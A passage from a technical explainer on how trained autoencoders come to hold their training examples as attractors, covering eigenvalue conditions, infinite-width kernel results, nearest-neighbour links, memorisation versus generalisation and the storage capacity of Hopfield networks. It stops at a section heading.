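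With φ(z) = zᵐ, λ is m for any number of hidden units, so width makes no difference, but depth does. In a network with ten hidden layers of one unit each, λ is m¹⁰, so one pass multiplies errors by the same factor as ten passes through a network with a single hidden layer. If m is ½, this factor is about 0.001. If m is 2, the ten-layer network multiplies errors by 1,024 instead of 2, so depth does not always favour attraction.

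### Fits that do not attract

The formula for λ also shows that some exact fits are not attractors. For the sigmoid, λ equals v/(1 + eᵛ), which drops below −1 once v is less than about −1.28. For any such v, choosing u so that k u φ(v) = 1 still gives an exact fit. With two hidden units, v = −2 and u ≈ 4.19 copy x perfectly, but λ is about −1.76, so each pass enlarges a small error by about three quarters and reverses its sign. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use the same fact, that the ratio φ′(z)z/φ(z) exceeds 1 in absolute value throughout some interval, to prove that infinitely many such fits exist. They conclude that attractors come from training.

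That conclusion seems right, but training does not always avoid the bad fits. Starting from u = 4.1 and v = −2.1, the equations lead to v ≈ −1.98 and λ ≈ −1.74, so the example repels. The paper's summary describes the theorem as proving that an autoencoder trained on one example stores it as an attractor, but the body contains only the weaker claim that suitable starting values and a suitable width will make it an attractor.

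A network whose weights are all zero satisfies the starting conditions for any training example, even though the conditions require the weights to contain the example before training begins. If its units are sigmoids, u and v can only rise from zero, and while v is positive λ never exceeds about 0.28. Training a sigmoid network from zero on a single example therefore always makes that example an attractor, whatever the network's width. With two hidden units, λ ends at about 0.09, well below the 0.263 of the run that started from 1. This fits the experimental finding that smaller starting weights usually gave more attractors. If φ(0) = 0, as with tanh, a network with all-zero weights cannot learn, because every update is zero. In practice, networks start from random weights, which do not meet the conditions exactly.

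### Why errors multiply along a sequence

The one-example theorem extends to a network that learns to turn one image into the next. The equations for u and v stay the same, because they never involved the content of the image. Suppose that a separate network handles each step of a loop of n images, all scaled to length 1. After training, the network for step i is

fᵢ(z) = k uᵢ φ(vᵢ xᵢᵀz) xᵢ₊₁

An input x₁ with a small error δ along x₁ produces x₂ with an error of λ₁δ along x₂. The next network turns this into x₃ with an error of λ₂λ₁δ along x₃. After a full round, the error is λ₁λ₂…λₙδ, again along x₁, so a loop can be stable even if some of its steps enlarge errors.

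The product rule can fail when a single network learns the whole loop, because errors can then change direction. Suppose one step deletes horizontal errors and turns vertical errors into horizontal ones twice as large, and the next step deletes vertical errors and turns horizontal ones into vertical ones twice as large. Both Jacobians have only zero eigenvalues, but a vertical error is four times as large after each round, so the loop repels. Something like this may partly explain why the narrow networks in the experiments lost whole loops.

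### Infinitely wide networks

With several examples, the weights no longer reduce to two numbers, and a different simplification is needed. In a very wide network with suitably scaled random starting weights, each weight has to move only a little for the network to fit its data. Its output is then almost a linear function of the changes in the weights, although it remains nonlinear in the input. In the limit of infinite width, a fixed similarity function between inputs, the neural tangent kernel, determines the result of training. Jiang and Pehlevan used this limit to study autoencoders made of sigmoid units. Training to zero loss gives the function

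f(x) = f₀(x) + (X − f₀(X)) K⁻¹ k(x)

Here f₀ is the untrained network, and the columns of X are the training examples, so X − f₀(X) contains the errors that training has to correct. The matrix K holds the similarity between each pair of examples, and k(x) lists the similarities between x and each example. A new input therefore receives a mixture of the corrections for the training examples, weighted by how similar it is to them. At a training example, the mixture contains only that example's own correction, and the copy is exact. Taking derivatives gives the trained Jacobian:

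J(x) = J₀(x) + (X − f₀(X)) K⁻¹ ∂k/∂x

The trained Jacobian is thus the untrained one plus a term that depends on how quickly the similarities change as the input moves.

The untrained part is small because the slope of the sigmoid is at most ¼. In a network with one hidden layer, the two random weight matrices together stretch a vector by a factor of at most about 2, so the Jacobian's norm (the most it can stretch any vector) is at most about ½. Each extra layer reduces this bound by another factor of four.

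With a single training example, the second term fades as the network gets deeper. Each sigmoid layer makes different inputs more alike, until the similarity function is nearly constant and its derivative nearly zero. The trained Jacobian then stays close to the untrained one, and the example becomes an attractor. In simulations with 32-dimensional inputs and 1,000 units per hidden layer, training changed the largest eigenvalue less as the number of layers grew, and Jiang and Pehlevan found it close to its starting value even with two or three layers of weights. The argument does not extend to several examples, because with a constant similarity function the network could not distinguish them and so could not fit them. For several examples, they studied a network with a single hidden layer.

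### Several examples and the size of the inputs

Whether several examples become attractors in this limit depends on the norm (length) of the input vectors. If the norm is small, the hidden units receive values near zero, where the sigmoid is close to the straight line z/4 + ½, so the whole network behaves like a linear map plus a constant. If such a map fixes two points, it also fixes the whole line through them, and if it fixes three, it fixes the plane through them. In general, n examples leave n − 1 directions in which the Jacobian has eigenvalue exactly 1. Jiang and Pehlevan prove this for linearly independent examples of equal norm and hidden units with an exactly straight-line activation. They also show that all other eigenvalues are smaller than 1 if the norm is below about 2√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. A single example leaves no direction with eigenvalue 1, so it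 can be an attractor on its own.

An image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a norm of at most √d, so ordinary images meet the condition for failure. The result is only approximate for them, because inputs near the top of that range reach the curved part of the sigmoid, and even slight curvature can push an eigenvalue below 1.

When the norm r is large, most hidden units sit at the flat ends of the sigmoid, so the untrained Jacobian is close to zero. The similarity of an example to itself grows in proportion to r, as r/(4π√d), while the similarity between different examples levels off. Each example's correction therefore acts almost alone. Near an example, the rate at which its similarity changes has a norm of about 1/(8π√d). The second term of the Jacobian then has norm

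r × (4π√d/r) × 1/(8π√d) = ½

All the eigenvalues are at most about ½ in absolute value, so every training example is an attractor. The same approximation shows how the network restores a faded copy of an example. If the input is b times a training example x, the output is about b√(2/(1 + b²)) times x. If the input starts at half strength, successive passes give 0.63, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.92 times x.

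This calculation is not a proof for any particular norm, because Jiang and Pehlevan let r grow without limit. They also replaced the sigmoid with a similar curve for which the kernel has a known formula. The calculation assumes that no two examples point in nearly the same direction, although a separate one allows examples that point in exactly opposite directions.

### Simulations with small networks

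Jiang and Pehlevan tested both predictions by training networks with plain gradient descent to a loss below 10⁻⁷, repeating each setting 100 times. In the first test, the examples were random ten-dimensional unit vectors, and the network had 1,000 hidden units. With 2, 5 and 8 examples, about 10%, 40% and 70% of the eigenvalues were near 1, matching the prediction of n − 1 out of ten for n examples.

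The second test used 32-dimensional inputs and 5, 20 or 40 examples. The largest eigenvalue fell as the norm of the inputs increased, and it approached ½ as the hidden layer got wider. With 40 examples, the attractors depend entirely on the sigmoid's nonlinearity, because an affine map that fixes 40 points in general position in 32 dimensions must be the identity, which has no attractors.

Larger norms also gave larger basins of attraction. The experimenters added random noise to the examples, ran a network with 10,000 hidden units for up to 50 passes, and counted an example as recovered if the mean squared error was below 0.01. The recovery rate rose with the norm and fell with the number of examples. The same held for MNIST digits, which needed larger norms because they have more dimensions. In networks with tanh units or another S-shaped function, the largest eigenvalue followed a similar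 curve but was higher at small norms. With more examples, training also needed larger inputs to reach the target loss in a reasonable time.

Attractors can survive outside the infinite-width limit. If the inputs grow while the hidden layer stays the same size, the weights must change a lot, and the theory no longer applies. In simulations of this case, the eigenvalues dropped close to zero. Jiang and Pehlevan suggest that the large updates push the hidden units to the flat ends of the sigmoid, which makes the network almost insensitive to small changes in its input.

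In some networks, larger inputs are weaker attractors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2018) analysed a network with an infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units, whose weights are random and fixed, so that only the output layer learns. They found that the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian at an example x is ‖x‖²/(‖x‖² + 1). This is always below 1, but it rises from 0.5 for an example of norm 1 to 0.99 for one of norm 10, and attraction weakens as it approaches 1.

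### Many examples in ordinary networks

That ReLU theorem covers any number of examples, but it assumes that different examples produce perpendicular responses in the hidden layer. ReLU units never output negative numbers, so two responses are perpendicular only if no hidden unit responds to both examples. In a wide layer with Gaussian random weights, a fixed share of the units responds to both. The assumption therefore fails with as few as two examples, and the theorem is better read as a rough description of the case where responses barely overlap.

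There is still no proof for the networks used in the experiments. It would have to show that gradient descent on the plain copying loss, starting from ordinary random weights, turns many examples into attractors in a network of finite width, preferably a deep one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues extended one of their invariants to several examples. If the starting weights are built from the examples, every output remains a weighted sum of them throughout training. They found no counterpart to the invariant that keeps the hidden units equal, so the problem does not reduce to a few numbers. They thought an extension might be possible for mutually perpendicular examples of length 1.

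The starting weights alone do not determine whether training creates attractors either. *Eigenvalues of Autoencoders in Training and at Initialization* (Dees, Agarwala and Lowman, 2022) tracked the Jacobian's eigenvalues in autoencoders learning MNIST digits. Within a few passes over the data, the eigenvalues had moved away from their starting distribution and resembled those of fully trained networks. This is consistent with the infinite-width formula, which also predicts a change when there are several examples. But the result for a single example, where the Jacobian barely changes, is therefore a poor guide to ordinary training.

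Later work has partly filled the gap with more tractable models. In *Kernel Memory Networks*, Iatropoulos, Brea and Gerstner (2022) studied memories that repeatedly apply Jiang and Pehlevan's formula for f, with the untrained output set to zero. They proved that if the stored patterns are attractors, the fit with the smallest weights maximises a lower bound on the size of the basins. In kernel regression, gradient descent from zero finds this fit, which is a reason to expect training to favour wide basins.

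Whether the patterns are attractors depends on the kernel. Iatropoulos and colleagues give a kernel that makes them attractors, exp(−(D/r)ᵝ), where D is the distance between two inputs. As β grows, the kernel's value approaches 1 for inputs closer than r and 0 for inputs further apart. In the limit, if the patterns are more than 2r apart, any input within r of a pattern reaches it in one pass. Apart from an exceptional case, the only other possible attractor is the all-zero state, where inputs far from every pattern end up. The proof covers many patterns at once, but Iatropoulos and colleagues chose the kernel for this purpose, and it is not the tangent kernel of an ordinary network.

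Zeno, Ongie and colleagues (2023), in *How do Minimum-Norm Shallow Denoisers Look in Function Space?*, study networks of finite width in which both layers learn. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and a skip connection that adds a linear function of the input to the output. Training uses noisy copies of each example and a tiny penalty on the size of the weights, and the theory describes the exact fit with the smallest weights. For one-dimensional data, Zeno and colleagues found that function exactly. It is flat across the range of noisy copies around each example and linear between neighbouring flat stretches.

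If the examples are −1 and 1, with noise of up to 0.5 in either direction, the function returns −1 for inputs below −0.5, 1 for inputs above 0.5, and 2y for an input y in between. Applied repeatedly from 0.2, it gives 0.4, 0.8 and then exactly 1. Zeno and colleagues prove that applying the function once brings every input closer to some example, except for a single point between each pair of neighbouring examples, which is 0 here.

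The function is flat near each training example because the loss requires the network to map every noisy copy to its original. The theory adds a description of the function farther out, where there are no training data. In more than one dimension, Zeno and colleagues have exact solutions only for special arrangements, such as examples on a single line or on rays that meet at obtuse angles. They also had to assume that the function is constant on a full ball around each example.

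Without the noise, the fit with the smallest weights in this type of network is the identity, because the skip connection can copy the input without adding to the penalty. A preference for small weights is therefore not enough to produce attractors. In a linear network without a skip connection, the same preference gives a projection, and with noisy data it gives flat stretches around the examples. The solution that training reaches depends on the architecture and the loss as well as the optimiser.

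There is some evidence that ordinary training finds such smallest-weight fits if it includes weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. *When Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) compared standard training with weight decay to a special method that forces an exact fit with the smallest weights. The two gave similar results for where starting points ended up, including how many converged close to a training point. However, the networks in the main autoencoder experiments were trained without weight decay, so this is little evidence about them.

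The table lists the conditions that affect whether examples become attractors. "Proved" means proved for the stated model, which is usually much simpler than the networks in the experiments.

| Condition | Effect on attractors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Loss reached | Zero loss makes every example a fixed point | Proved |
| | A loss of about 10⁻⁸ is low enough in practice | Only observed |
| Nonlinearity | A linear network trained from zero makes no example an attractor | Proved |
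| | Some nonlinear units store far more examples than others | Only observed |
| Depth | More layers strengthen attraction for one example, with units φ(z) = zᵐ and m below 1 | Proved |
| | Deeper networks store more of many examples | Only observed |
| Width | More units strengthen attraction for one example, with units φ(z) = e²ᶻ and matched starting values | Proved |
| | Wider networks usually store more of many examples | Only observed |
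| Input norm | With small inputs, n examples leave n − 1 eigenvalues of exactly 1, for one infinitely wide hidden layer of straight-line units | Proved |
| | With large inputs, networks of S-shaped units make several examples attractors | Only observed, with an approximate calculation in support |
| Number of examples | A single example becomes an attractor in a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and all-zero starting weights | Proved |
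| | Many examples become attractors in deep networks of finite width with random starting weights | Only observed |

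## What retrieval implies for inputs the network has not seen

If every training example is an attractor, a new input that is passed through the autoencoder enough times will usually end at one of them. Whether this counts as generalising depends on the measure, as the example with two training points showed. Jiang and Pehlevan judge a network by how well it copies its input, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues by how well it repairs damaged training images, though both measures can mislead. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prefer repair because the identity function copies perfectly without any training.

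### Copying and repair

An autoencoder with attractors cannot be the identity, but it can come very close. One example is f(x) = x + c(x − x³)/2, which is the earlier cubic when c is 1. The points −1 and 1 are attractors for any c between 0 and 2. With c = 0.01, one pass maps 0.2 to 0.20096, an almost exact copy. After about 460 passes the value reaches 0.9, and it then converges to 1.

The network that stored 2,000 MNIST digits behaved similarly, copying new digits well after one pass and returning stored digits after many. If its one-pass error of 0.0135 is a squared error per pixel, with brightness from 0 to 1, then a uniformly grey image of average brightness would score about 0.095, seven times worse. So the network had learned a good deal about copying digits it had never seen. Jiang and Pehlevan's verdict fits the result of many passes, but it seems too harsh for a single pass, which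 is all that most uses of an autoencoder involve.

A network's success at repairing damaged training images is good evidence of memory, but it is not generalisation in the usual sense, because the network is tested only on images whose originals were in the training set. A program that stored the training set in a file and returned the image closest to the input would also restore most damaged images, without having learned anything about images in general.

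Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave the right definition open. A harder test would be to damage images the network has never seen and ask it for the originals. The identity function would fail this test because it keeps the damage, and the file of training images would fail because it doesn't contain the originals.

### A single training example

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) studied the extreme case of one training image. They trained many networks to copy a handwritten 7, then fed them other digits, pictures of clothing and artificial patterns. Every network fitted the 7, but what it did with other inputs depended on its architecture and depth.

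All of these networks could represent the identity. With ReLU units this takes two units per pixel, one for positive values and one for negative, since x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). The fully connected networks did not learn it. One with a single layer of weights copied the part of the input that lay along the 7 and multiplied the rest by its random starting weights, so an unrelated image came out as noise. Networks with around six layers tended to return the 7 whatever the input. Deep linear networks did too, though the 7 must come out fainter or brighter depending on the input, because halving a linear network's input halves its output.

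Convolutional networks with 5-by-5 filters and up to about five layers learned a fairly accurate identity function from the single training image, a 7, with some artefacts at the edges. The paper's summary gives the limit as ten layers. Networks of intermediate depth behaved like edge detectors, and the 20-layer network returned the 7 for every input.

One convolutional layer learns to copy because it applies the same small filter at every position. On a greyscale image, a 5-by-5 filter has only 25 weights, which must fit all 784 output pixels of the 7. If the patches of the 7 are varied enough, only one filter matches all the pixels. That filter has a 1 at its centre and 0 everywhere else, so it copies any image.

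This counting argument does not apply to networks with several layers, since a middle layer with 128 channels has about 410,000 weights and many settings of them fit the 7. But a shallow convolutional network also has trouble producing the same output for every input. To draw a 7 on a blank input, it must make each output pixel depend on its position, which it can detect only from the border of the image. Information travels two pixels per layer, so in a five-layer network the pixels in the middle of a 28-by-28 image get no signal from the border and all come out the same. Zhang and colleagues found that the 20-layer networks build the 7 inwards from the borders over many layers.

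Larger filters and smaller training images also pushed networks towards the constant, but adding channels had little effect. A network with 1,024 channels (about 25 million weights per middle layer) still copied well, while 20-layer networks learned the constant even with many more channels. As with the stored digits, the number of parameters is a poor guide to what the network learns.

With one stored example, a perfect score for repair means only that the network ignores its input. The 20-layer network gets a perfect score because it restores any damaged 7, but it would also turn a picture of a shoe into a 7. The five-layer network scores zero because it copies the damage.

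With a larger training set of 60,000 digits, a 20-layer convolutional network did learn a reasonable approximation to the identity, even on patterns that look nothing like digits. One-layer and ten-layer fully connected networks copied new digits and blends of digits well but failed on other patterns. One would expect this if training fixes a function only where the data vary. Digits hardly vary in the corners of the image, so a fully connected network learns little about copying patterns there, whereas a convolutional network reuses in the corners what it learns at the centre.

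Jiang and Pehlevan reach a similar conclusion from theory. Their result for one example explains why fully connected networks learn a constant map, since such a map has a single attractor whose basin is the whole space. With several examples, attractors depend on the norm of the inputs, so Jiang and Pehlevan argue that experiments with one example cannot settle which functions a network tends to learn.

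### Basins and nearest neighbours

When a network stores many examples, a new input may not end up at the nearest one in ordinary (Euclidean) distance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this in two dimensions, where they could draw the basins. They trained a network with 30 layers of 512 units on six points, then iterated it from 10,000 starting points on a grid. Every starting point went to a training point, but often not to the nearest one, and the borders between basins did not lie halfway between the points.

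Networks may behave differently in high dimensions. The network that stored 500 photographs recovered them at a rate very similar to that of a program that looks up the nearest stored photograph, across the kinds of damage tested. The researchers conjecture that basins in high-dimensional fully connected networks are closely related to nearest-neighbour regions.

That evidence is rather weak. Two methods can have the same success rate and still divide the input space differently. The test inputs were also damaged copies of stored photographs, which are easy cases for a lookup. Adding random noise to an image with 12,288 pixel values raises its squared distance to every stored photograph by almost the same amount, so the nearest one rarely changes. Photographs of something new, which are the inputs that matter for generalisation, have no obvious match. A better test would iterate the network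 from thousands of new photographs and count how often each ends at its nearest stored photograph.

If the conjecture is right and the stored examples have labels, we can use retrieval to predict a new input's label by following the input to its attractor and reading off the label there. This is the nearest-neighbour classifier. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with two classes and unlimited data, its error is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest error any classifier could achieve. If R is 5%, the nearest-neighbour error is at most 9.5%.

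Suppose an input x belongs to one class with probability p and to the other with probability 1 − p. The best possible error at x, r, is the smaller of the two. With unlimited data, the nearest stored example is so close to x that its label has practically the same probabilities. The label of x and the stored label are independent, so they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals 2r(1 − r). This curve bends downwards, so its average over all inputs is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the average of r.

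If labels are never ambiguous, R is zero, and pure lookup makes no errors in the limit where the number of examples grows without bound and the dimension stays fixed. A system that stores every example and computes only distances can therefore predict very well with enough data. Five hundred photographs in 12,288 dimensions are far from that limit, so the nearest stored photograph to a new picture of a dog may well show a different kind of object.

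### Infinitely wide and deep classifiers

The infinite-width theory gives a more direct link between autoencoders and classifiers. If we ignore the output of the untrained network, the formula for a trained autoencoder is f(x) = X K⁻¹ k(x), a weighted mixture of the training images in X. Replacing the images with their labels gives the formula for a classifier with the same hidden layers and leaves the mixing weights K⁻¹ k(x) unchanged. So the classifier mixes the training labels in the same proportions as the autoencoder mixes the training images in a single pass.

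*Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2022) works out what happens to such classifiers when the depth also goes to infinity. The two classes are labelled −1 and 1, and the prediction is the sign of the output. The limiting behaviour depends on averages of the nonlinearity φ and its slope φ′ over standard Gaussian inputs.

| Nonlinearity | Example | Rule in the limit | Reaches the lowest achievable error? |
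|---|---|---|---|
| φ and φ′ both average zero | (x² − 1)/√2 | Label of the nearest training example | Not in general |
| φ averages zero, φ′ does not | (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12 | Vote of all examples, weighted by closeness | Yes, if the weights suit the dimension of the data |
| φ does not average zero | ReLU | Most common label in the training set | Not in general |

(The last row holds for all the nonlinearities that anyone has worked out so far, though not yet for every possible one.)

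In the weighted vote, each example counts roughly in proportion to 1/Dᵅ, where D is its distance from the new input. The weight becomes infinite as D shrinks to zero, so the classifier still fits every training label exactly. Suppose one example labelled 1 lies at distance 1, and three examples labelled −1 lie at distance 2. If α is 1, the votes are 1 against 1.5, and the prediction is −1. If α is 2, the votes are 1 against 0.75, and the prediction is 1. As α increases from near zero, the classifier moves from a majority vote towards the nearest neighbour's label.

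The classifier reaches the lowest achievable error when α equals d, the dimension of the data. The nonlinearity determines α through the formula

α = −2 log(A²)/log(B)

where A is the average slope of φ and B is the average squared slope. For the cubic in the table, A² is ½ and B is 2, so α is 2 and the network is optimal for two-dimensional data. For other dimensions, Radhakrishnan and colleagues give similar polynomials with different coefficients. In these networks, then, exact fitting costs nothing in the long run, and blending the stored examples does better than returning the closest one.

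The theorem is less informative about real networks than its title suggests. Ordinary ReLU networks predict far better than a majority vote, so the infinite-depth limit leaves out whatever makes them work. The guarantee also holds only as the number of examples, n, goes to infinity, and convergence is logarithmically slow. If the gap to the best error shrinks like 1/log n, halving it requires squaring n.

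The result does not apply to autoencoders either. For the nonlinearities in the first two rows, the output of the infinitely deep network is close to zero for every input except the training examples. A classifier still works, because the sign of its output determines the class however small the output is. An autoencoder would return an almost blank image even for a slightly damaged training example, so the networks that classify best in this limit would not work as associative memories.

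### When storing examples helps

Vitaly Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that memorisation can be necessary for good generalisation, not merely harmless to it. In his definition, a learning algorithm memorises the label of a training example if the trained model gets that label right but would probably get it wrong had the example been left out of the training set. The input itself need not be recoverable from the model. A network that has fitted random labels has memorised almost all of them by this definition.

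Feldman's explanation is that real data have a long tail, meaning many rare kinds of example. Suppose 1,000 rare species each account for one in 10,000 bird photographs, so together they make up 10% of the data. In a training set of 10,000 photographs, about 370 of these species will appear exactly once, and those 370 will make up about 3.7% of a test set. A learner that treats single odd examples as noise will get most of those test photographs wrong, while one that stores the labels of such examples has a chance of getting them right.

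A learner cannot tell from a single example whether it shows a rare species or is mislabelled, as *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out. A model tends to memorise both, but only memorising the real rare case helps with any test example. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that if many labels are wrong, memorising them may do more harm than good. It is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets.

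Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, find that memorisation can help or harm prediction in linear models with more weights than examples. They assume a prior, which is a probability distribution over the true weights. Depending on how the noise compares with thresholds set by this prior, the best predictions require a training error either far below the noise level or close to it.

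Storing rare cases may also help with combinations of them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) gives conditions under which a model that has learned rare features separately can handle test cases that combine several, even if no such combination was in the training set. In one task, predicting the sum of the digits in a three-digit number, memorisation helped on both familiar and unfamiliar combinations.

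Many tasks require both a rule and a list of exceptions. The past tense of "jump" follows a rule, but a learner has to remember that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, turned this into a problem they could solve exactly. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors with d entries. With probability 1 − ε, an input x gets the label sign(w·x), where w is a fixed hidden vector. With probability ε, its label is a fact, drawn at random from 1 and −1. The learner does not know which labels are facts.

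The learner's generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which it departs from the rule, and its memorisation error is the share of the training facts that it gets wrong. A learner that knew only the rule would have a generalisation error of zero and a memorisation error of 50%, because a random label agrees with the rule half the time. The nearest-neighbour classifier recalls every fact, but when d is large and the number of examples is proportional to d, it labels new inputs little better than chance, because the nearest example to a new input is almost perpendicular to it.

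To the learner, the facts are label noise, because each fact contradicts the rule with probability ½ and a fraction ε/2 of all labels is therefore wrong. Research on noisy labels usually examines whether fitting them does harm. Here the learner must also reproduce them, and this changes which methods work well.

A rough calculation for kernel regression shows why. When d is large, different inputs are nearly perpendicular, and many kernels behave approximately like

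K(x, x′) = a (x·x′)/d + b, with b present only if x and x′ are the same input

The a term depends on the overlap between different inputs, so the network can use it to learn the rule. The b term is nonzero only when an input is paired with itself, so it can help store individual labels but does not contribute directly to predictions for new inputs. Training with a penalty λ on the size of the solution gives the training examples the coefficients (aG + (b + λ)I)⁻¹ y, where G holds the overlaps (x·x′)/d between training inputs and y holds the labels.

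For new inputs, the sign of the prediction depends on b and λ only through the ratio (b + λ)/a. Some value of this ratio gives the lowest generalisation error, and any kernel whose b/a is below that value can reach it by raising λ. But on a training input, the output differs from the label by λ times that input's coefficient, so perfect recall of the facts requires λ to go to zero. A kernel can therefore combine perfect recall with the lowest generalisation error only if its b/a already equals the best value.

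Farné and colleagues found that all the nonlinear kernels they considered can fit every label as the regularisation penalty goes to zero. But generalisation is often best with a penalty above zero, which makes recall of the facts worse. Many kernels reach the best generalisation error after tuning, but far fewer do so while recalling every fact. Spare capacity makes it possible to store the facts, and the kernel and the penalty determine how much of it is used for this.

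In a version of the task on CIFAR10 images, fixed kernels showed the same trade-off. Deeper networks that learned their own representations largely avoided it, recalling the facts while generalising better. This is encouraging for ordinary networks, but the evidence is experimental, and the exact solution covers only fixed features and kernels.

### Attractors that are not training examples

Networks that store more than their training set can still have attractors. Fumero and colleagues looked for them in ordinary autoencoders with a bottleneck. The encoder E compresses an image into a short list of numbers called the latent code, and the decoder D turns the code back into an image. They iterated the map from codes to codes, f(z) = E(D(z)), instead of feeding images back in. If z is a fixed point of this map, then D(z) is a fixed point of the whole autoencoder, because D(E(D(z))) = D(z).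 Decoding an attractor therefore shows what the network stores there.

In a comparison of 30 autoencoders, the networks whose attractors looked least like training images were the best at copying new ones. This is a correlation, and bottleneck width is an obvious common cause. A bottleneck of two or four numbers cannot describe a photograph well, so a very narrow network will copy new images badly whether or not it memorises.

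Fumero and colleagues also compared stages of training, with the bottleneck fixed. At intervals while training an MNIST autoencoder with 128 latent numbers, they iterated it from 5,000 training images, 5,000 test images and 5,000 random codes. At first almost all of these starting points led to one attractor. The number of distinct attractors then grew, and levelled off at about the same time as the test error. Over the same period the attractors became less like individual training images. They describe this as a move from memorisation to generalisation. The early stage may not be memorisation, though, because one blurry average digit could also score high on their lenient measure. Their test with smaller training sets is closer to the memorisation described earlier. With the bottleneck again at 128, autoencoders trained on fewer images had attractors that resembled the training images more.

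One theorem relates an autoencoder's test error to its attractors. The squared error on a new image is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the squared distance from the image to the decoded version of its nearest attractor. The second is the squared distance from the image's code to that attractor, multiplied by a constant that limits how much the decoder can stretch distances. So an autoencoder should copy new images well if its attractors are good prototypes and cover the space of codes densely.

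The inequality is false as stated. Let the encoder be E(x) = −x/2 and the decoder D(z) = z, so that the only attractor is 0. The network maps the input 1 to −0.5, a squared error of 2.25, but the bound is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Doubling the right-hand side fixes the inequality, because (a + b)² is never more than 2a² + 2b². The corrected theorem still gives only an upper bound on the error. Sparse attractors make that bound large, but the error can still be small, as it was for the MNIST network that stored 2,000 digits and copied new digits well in one pass.

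Attractors may be more useful for recognising unfamiliar inputs than for predicting copying error. Fumero and colleagues took a large autoencoder that had learned to fill in missing parts of ImageNet photographs, and found the attractors for 2,000 training images. They scored each new image by how far its path stayed from those attractors when they applied the network repeatedly. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet images, the method wrongly accepted between 26% and 30% of images from four other collections. A standard method based on distances between features wrongly accepted between 31% and 88%. The advantage was large for photographs of scenes and only about one percentage point for plants and animals.

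The attractors of very large autoencoders need not look like photographs. The researchers computed 4,096 attractors for the autoencoder inside the image generator Stable Diffusion, starting from random noise. When decoded, these attractors looked like textures and geometric patterns. Combinations of a few of them reproduced images from six datasets better than combinations of random codes did, so the attractors seem to work as building blocks rather than stored pictures.

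### Models that do not return their own input

All of this depends on feeding the network's output back in as its next input. A classifier does not allow this, because it turns the 12,288 numbers of a small photograph into a handful of scores, one per category. It therefore has no fixed points or basins in the space of images, and the eigenvalue test does not apply. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same training methods as for classifiers, with similar architectures, and they hope that attractors will help explain why classifiers generalise. That hope is reasonable, but the mixture formula above covers only a single pass through an infinitely wide network.

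Fumero and colleagues suggest adding a decoder to a trained encoder so that codes can be repeatedly decoded and re-encoded, though the result then describes the two networks together. They tried this with DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two image encoders that were not trained to reproduce their inputs. Over 300 passes the codes stayed bounded, but the change between passes levelled off after about 150 passes instead of falling to zero, so the sequences had not settled at a point.

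They also iterated two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2, by feeding the final layer's representation of a text back in at the first layer. Across 1,000 texts, the changes from one iteration to the next shrank and the representations did not grow without bound. The researchers call this result preliminary and did not examine whether the sequences reach attractors or what such attractors would contain.

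## What happens when a memory is loaded past its capacity

The more images Fumero and colleagues used to train an autoencoder, the less its attractors resembled individual training images. It is hard to predict when this will happen in a trained network, but physicists have worked out what happens in Hopfield networks, which store random patterns up to a sharp limit. If the patterns share a hidden structure, a Hopfield network loaded far beyond that limit can store the structure instead.

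### Interference between random patterns

A Hopfield network of N units that stores P random patterns and starts exactly at one of them will stay there if the total input to each unit has the same sign as the unit's value. This input has two parts. The pattern itself contributes the correct value with strength 1. The other patterns contribute about NP terms of size 1/N, each as likely to be positive as negative, so their sum has a mean of zero and a variance of about NP × 1/N² = P/N. A textbook chapter, *Deterministic Hopfield Networks*, calls this sum the cross-talk.

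A unit takes the wrong value if the cross-talk opposes the correct value and is larger than 1. In a large network the cross-talk has a Gaussian distribution, so the chance of a wrong value is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds √(N/P). With N = 1,000 units, this is about 4 in a million for P = 50 patterns, 0.36% for 138 and 1.3% for 200.

These figures cover only the first update. Each wrong unit changes the input to all the others, so more of them may flip. *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, 1985) works out where this process ends in a very large network. The flips tend to move the state towards other patterns that it already slightly resembled, which raises the variance of the cross-talk from P/N to rP/N. The factor r depends on how many units a small extra input would flip, and more noise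 increases that number.

If P/N is below 0.138, this feedback settles. Just below the limit, r is about 1.5 and the network stops with about 1.5% of its units wrong. Above the limit, the equations have no solution in which the state still resembles the pattern. Amit and colleagues add that some states resembling a pattern may survive there, but a little randomness in the updates would soon move the network out of them. A network of 100,000 units should therefore recall any stored pattern almost perfectly when it holds 13,000 random patterns, but none when it holds 15,000.

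This result explained why Hopfield's simulations had suggested a capacity of 0.1N to 0.2N even though other researchers had proved that the patterns are stable only if P is below N/(2 ln N). For a million units, the proven limit is about 36,000 patterns, compared with 138,000 under this result. The lower figure applies if every unit must be right, and the higher one if a small share of errors is acceptable.

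Above capacity, the network settles in spin-glass states, which are stable but resemble the stored patterns only by chance. The name comes from magnets with random, conflicting interactions. Spin-glass states also exist below capacity, and once P/N exceeds 0.051 their energy is lower than that of the stored patterns. Recall still works between 0.051 and 0.138, because high energy barriers keep a network that starts near a pattern from moving away from it.

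Amit and colleagues used the replica method, which calculates the typical behaviour of a system with random parameters. The method averages over several identical copies of the system and then lets the number of copies go to zero, a step that has no general justification. They also assumed replica symmetry, meaning that all pairs of copies are related in the same way. This assumption gives a slightly negative entropy at zero temperature, which is impossible. They expected that correcting this would raise the limit of 0.138 slightly, if at all.

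### Better connections and wider basins

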